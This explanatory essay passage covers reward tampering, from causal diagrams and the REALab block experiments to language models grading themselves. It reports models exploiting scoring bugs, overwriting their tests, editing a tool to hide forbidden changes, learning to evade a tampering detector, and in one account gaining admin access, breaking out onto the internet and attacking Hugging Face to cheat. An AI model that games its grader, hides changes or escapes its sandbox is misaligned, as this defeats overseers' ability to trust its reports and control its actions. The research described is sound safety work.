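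Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when tampering would increase an agent's reward. These graphs have a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for every other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. For a robot that acts once, one path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward. If the robot can alter the register, a second path runs from its action through the register to the reward, bypassing the state of the world.

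An agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would raise its observed reward. It has no such goal if the diagram has no path through the register. Tampering may not be worthwhile even if there is a path, because the diagram shows only which variables can affect which others.

Sliding and walking look the same in the diagram because both follow the path through the world, which is the one the designer wanted the robot to use. The diagram can therefore reveal an opportunity to tamper but not a mistake in the collision code.

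### Planning with the current reward function

One remedy is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary agent scores each future time t with the reward function in force at t, so a plan can score higher by changing the function. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea Everitt and colleagues credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at time k scores every future state with the reward function it has at k. If Θ denotes the reward function's settings, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

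In Start, the robot's current reward function gives 1 per step at Goal. Under that function, walking is worth 8.18 and tampering is worth 0, because a robot that tampered would never get to Goal. A robot with an accurate model of the world would therefore walk. But the remedy doesn't constrain the model, and a robot that planned with the buggy simulator would value sliding at 8.90.

| How the robot evaluates plans | Choice in the buggy simulator | Choice in an accurate simulator |
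|---|---|---|
| By the register's future readings | Tamper | Tamper |
| By its current reward function | Slide | Walk |

Correcting the physics does not stop the tampering, and the slide remains if only the planning is corrected. This somewhat supports the narrow view, since it suggests two faults that need separate repairs. But the example favours that conclusion because the slide does not touch the register. If the only way to reach the register were through a bug in the physics, as in Super Mario, either repair would stop the tampering.

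People sometimes have good reason to change an agent's reward, which complicates the remedy. In the grid, the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent walks past. An agent that judges plans by its current function and foresees the correction will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding a correction as tampering too. They therefore describe another agent, which plans as if it would follow its current function for ever, although it will follow whatever function it has at each moment. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

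The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if other people could inspect the function, because an agent might then want to change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. It would also fail if the function were stored in an object that physically blocked a doorway.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens still needs to predict what it will see after the tape comes off, so it has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds in its internal model. This would work only if the reward function could read that model correctly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods helps with a reward function that was wrong to begin with.

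### Whether a reward can forbid tampering

Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they doubt that the line between tampering and merely gaming a reward is precise. If the effects of tampering appear in the state, a reward function could in principle prohibit all of it. The designer of the walking robot would only have to give a large penalty in Tampered.

That works for the true reward, which is a mathematical function that no action can alter, but not for the number in the register. Once the robot has permanently set the register to 2, the output of the program containing the penalty no longer reaches the robot. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about rewards that depend on the agent's whole history. The original reward function cannot penalize the agent after a new one has replaced it.

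The designer could instead leave the register working and penalise the attempt. A penalty of more than 9.82 for the Tamper action would bring its observed return of 18 below walking's 8.18. But the penalty needed depends on what the robot can write to the register. If it could write 200 instead of 2, tampering would have an observed return of 1,800, and the penalty would have to be about 1,792. A penalty can therefore prevent tampering only if something else limits what the agent can do to the reward.

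Everyday cases are harder to classify than the register. In one experiment, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover the hand between the object and the camera. Krakovna and colleagues present this as gaming a reward that came from human feedback. Under the 2021 definitions it looks like input tampering, because the image no longer reliably showed whether the hand had grasped the object. Yet the hand only moved through the air, under physics that nobody has called faulty, and it changed neither the camera nor the learned reward function.

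In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) try to distinguish wireheading from ordinary action mathematically. Wireheading is an older word for tampering with one's own reward, and it comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains through implanted electrodes. In their model, the agent receives observations of the state instead of the state itself, and the observations determine its reward. An ordinary action affects the observations only by changing the state, whereas a wireheading action affects them in some other way, for example by distorting the measurement.

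Whether an action distorts the measurement or changes the state depends on how the modeller describes the state, although the distinction is clear in theory. If the state includes only the positions of the diamonds, putting tape on the lens distorts the measurement. If the state also includes the tape, applying it is an ordinary action that changes the state.

### Whether the broad view permits tampering

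On the broad view, the specification includes the environment, and the robot's environment lets it rewrite the register. If the designer asked for whatever behaviour scores best under the reward and environment together, the designer seems to have asked for tampering.

Krakovna and colleagues, who hold the broad view, reply that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. The assumption is true in a sandboxed simulator but false in the real world, where every specification exists physically, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. A task that depends on the assumption is therefore misspecified, like one that depends on legs being solid.

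This avoids the conclusion that the designer wanted tampering, but it is hard to reconcile with their definition of specification gaming, which requires the agent to satisfy the literal specification. The reward function the designer wrote gives 1 per step at Goal, and the robot that tampers scores 0 by that function. The robot satisfies only what the register contains after the tampering. If the register were the specification, no reading of it could be wrong, and nobody could call the robot's behaviour tampering.

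The register is also a problem for the narrow view. If the state of the world includes the register, the robot's reward is the register's value, and this reward function is the same in every version of the example. The designer's rule, 1 per step at Goal, becomes part of the dynamics because it describes how the register changes when the robot reaches Goal. Tampering is then a transition the designer overlooked, like the slide. If the dynamics are only the world in which the agent pursues its task, then the designer's own rule is part of that world and not part of the task.

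Defenders of the narrow view can avoid this problem by identifying the task with the intended reward, which depends on where the robot is and not on the register's value. This seems right to me in the example, since the designer wanted the robot at Goal and used the register to communicate that.

 But it also means that the task no longer appears anywhere in the MDP that the robot learns from, only in the designer's intentions.

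Tampering is even harder to identify when it changes human preferences. The traffic system that Krakovna and colleagues imagine could satisfy its users by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The register has a known correct reading, but people change their minds about where to go for many legitimate reasons, so there may be no uncorrupted preference to compare with the new one.

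### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers rewards. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) removed that channel so that agents could tamper with the reward. It stored the reward as the horizontal distance between two blocks, which an agent could push, carry or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupted a single reading, while moving the other corrupted every later reading as well.

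A single reward usually both defines the task and trains the agent, but Kumar and colleagues separate these functions. The true reward defines the task and is used only to evaluate the agent, which can neither see nor influence it. The agent learns from the feedback in the blocks. Because it can tamper only with that feedback, there is no puzzle about which specification a tampering agent satisfies.

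The paper acknowledges having no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the blocks in order. It can only measure the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used the simulator to test a remedy that builds on the corrupt-reward work. Everitt and colleagues had pointed out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt state's high observed reward is wrong. They proposed "decoupled" feedback, which gives the agent information about states other than the one it is in.

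Uesato and colleagues apply this to actions. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent does not need to add up future rewards. The agent adjusts its policy only for the action it asked about.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to pick an apple or push a block. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the apple and 0 for the push, but pushing adds 10 to the next approval reading the blocks show. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the push, so it learns to push. If it instead draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, half the readings for each action are 10 too high. The apple then averages 6 and the push averages 5, so the difference between them is still 1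 in the apple's favor.

The guarantee requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the agent asks about. The register in the walk/slide example instead replaces the reading with 2, so after tampering the robot would get the same answer to every question and learn nothing more.

In the main test, agents collected small apples worth 1 each and could end the episode with a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

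| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
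| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure reward had no incentive to touch the blocks, so its 6% tampering presumably reflects accidental knocks. The better decoupled agent matched that figure. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which removed any reason to set up future tampering. The agents trained on approval mostly gathered apples but disturbed the blocks when they happened to pass them. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by roughly half or more.

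Penalizing an agent when the detector flags tampering can teach it to avoid detection. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward, so the supervisor was unusually well informed, and each figure averages only two training runs. The results do show that an agent can tamper with its reward even when the simulated physics is correct. The blocks moved realistically, and the designers had deliberately put the reward where the agent could reach it.

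### Language models that alter their scoring

Language models often work on the same computers as the programs that grade them. Some also grade themselves. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward was an outside measure of quality.

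They first proved that tampering is the best policy under simple conditions. If a model can always get the maximum reward of 1 by tampering, and honest work earns at most some lower amount r on average, then tampering is better by at least 1 − r at any discount factor.

When their own marks determined the reward, models summarising news articles soon received about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries stayed around 0.05. When the reward came from outside the model, quality was about 0.20. The models' marks exceeded the true quality by about 0.92 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence and the rest came from control over the reward. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its marks but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do much of the task.

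More capable models tamper in less artificial settings. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them, so it is hard to blame the behaviour on a failure to communicate the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR figures in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts under the original instructions and 70% when the instructions forbade it.

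Training can strengthen the habit because it rewards exploits that raise the score. Rogero cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which versions of the model o3 learned that what their grader rewarded differed from what the humans wanted. As training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grader rewarded. A model that pursues a high score from its grader has a reason to alter the grader if it can. It is less clear whether more capable models hack more often, and Rogero finds studies that support each answer.

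Developers mostly respond to reward tampering by preventing the model from altering the grader. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately let a model in training overwrite the tests that determined its reward, and the model learned to replace them with tests it could not fail. The paper tests an intervention on the model's internal representations, but acknowledges that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler. *Maco-RL* (2026), a training method for agents, isolates and restores the protected test files so that a model's changes to them cannot affect its final score.

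*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, suggests that isolating the grader from the model can work well. In 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%), made by fourteen models, the model tried to raise its score without doing the work. One model tried to hide forbidden changes by editing the tool that collected its changes. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight of the 38 attempts did raise a score by exploiting the tasks themselves, and the developers set those scores to zero.

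Separating the grader from the agent changes the dynamics but not the reward. It enforces Sutton and Barto's rule that the agent must not be able to change the reward arbitrarily. Separation cannot improve tests that measure the wrong thing, so NIST, the US standards institute, says tasks and scoring functions should both capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion.

Everitt and colleagues doubted in 2021 that isolation would keep working as agents became more capable, and some evidence now supports that doubt. According to Rogero, OpenAI models gained administrator control of an internal software system during training in 2026. OpenAI revoked their access and patched the flaws, but within days the models found another way to use the system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. They seem to have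 been trying to get answers, not to control the grader, but a barrier that fails to keep a model away from the answers may not protect the grader either.
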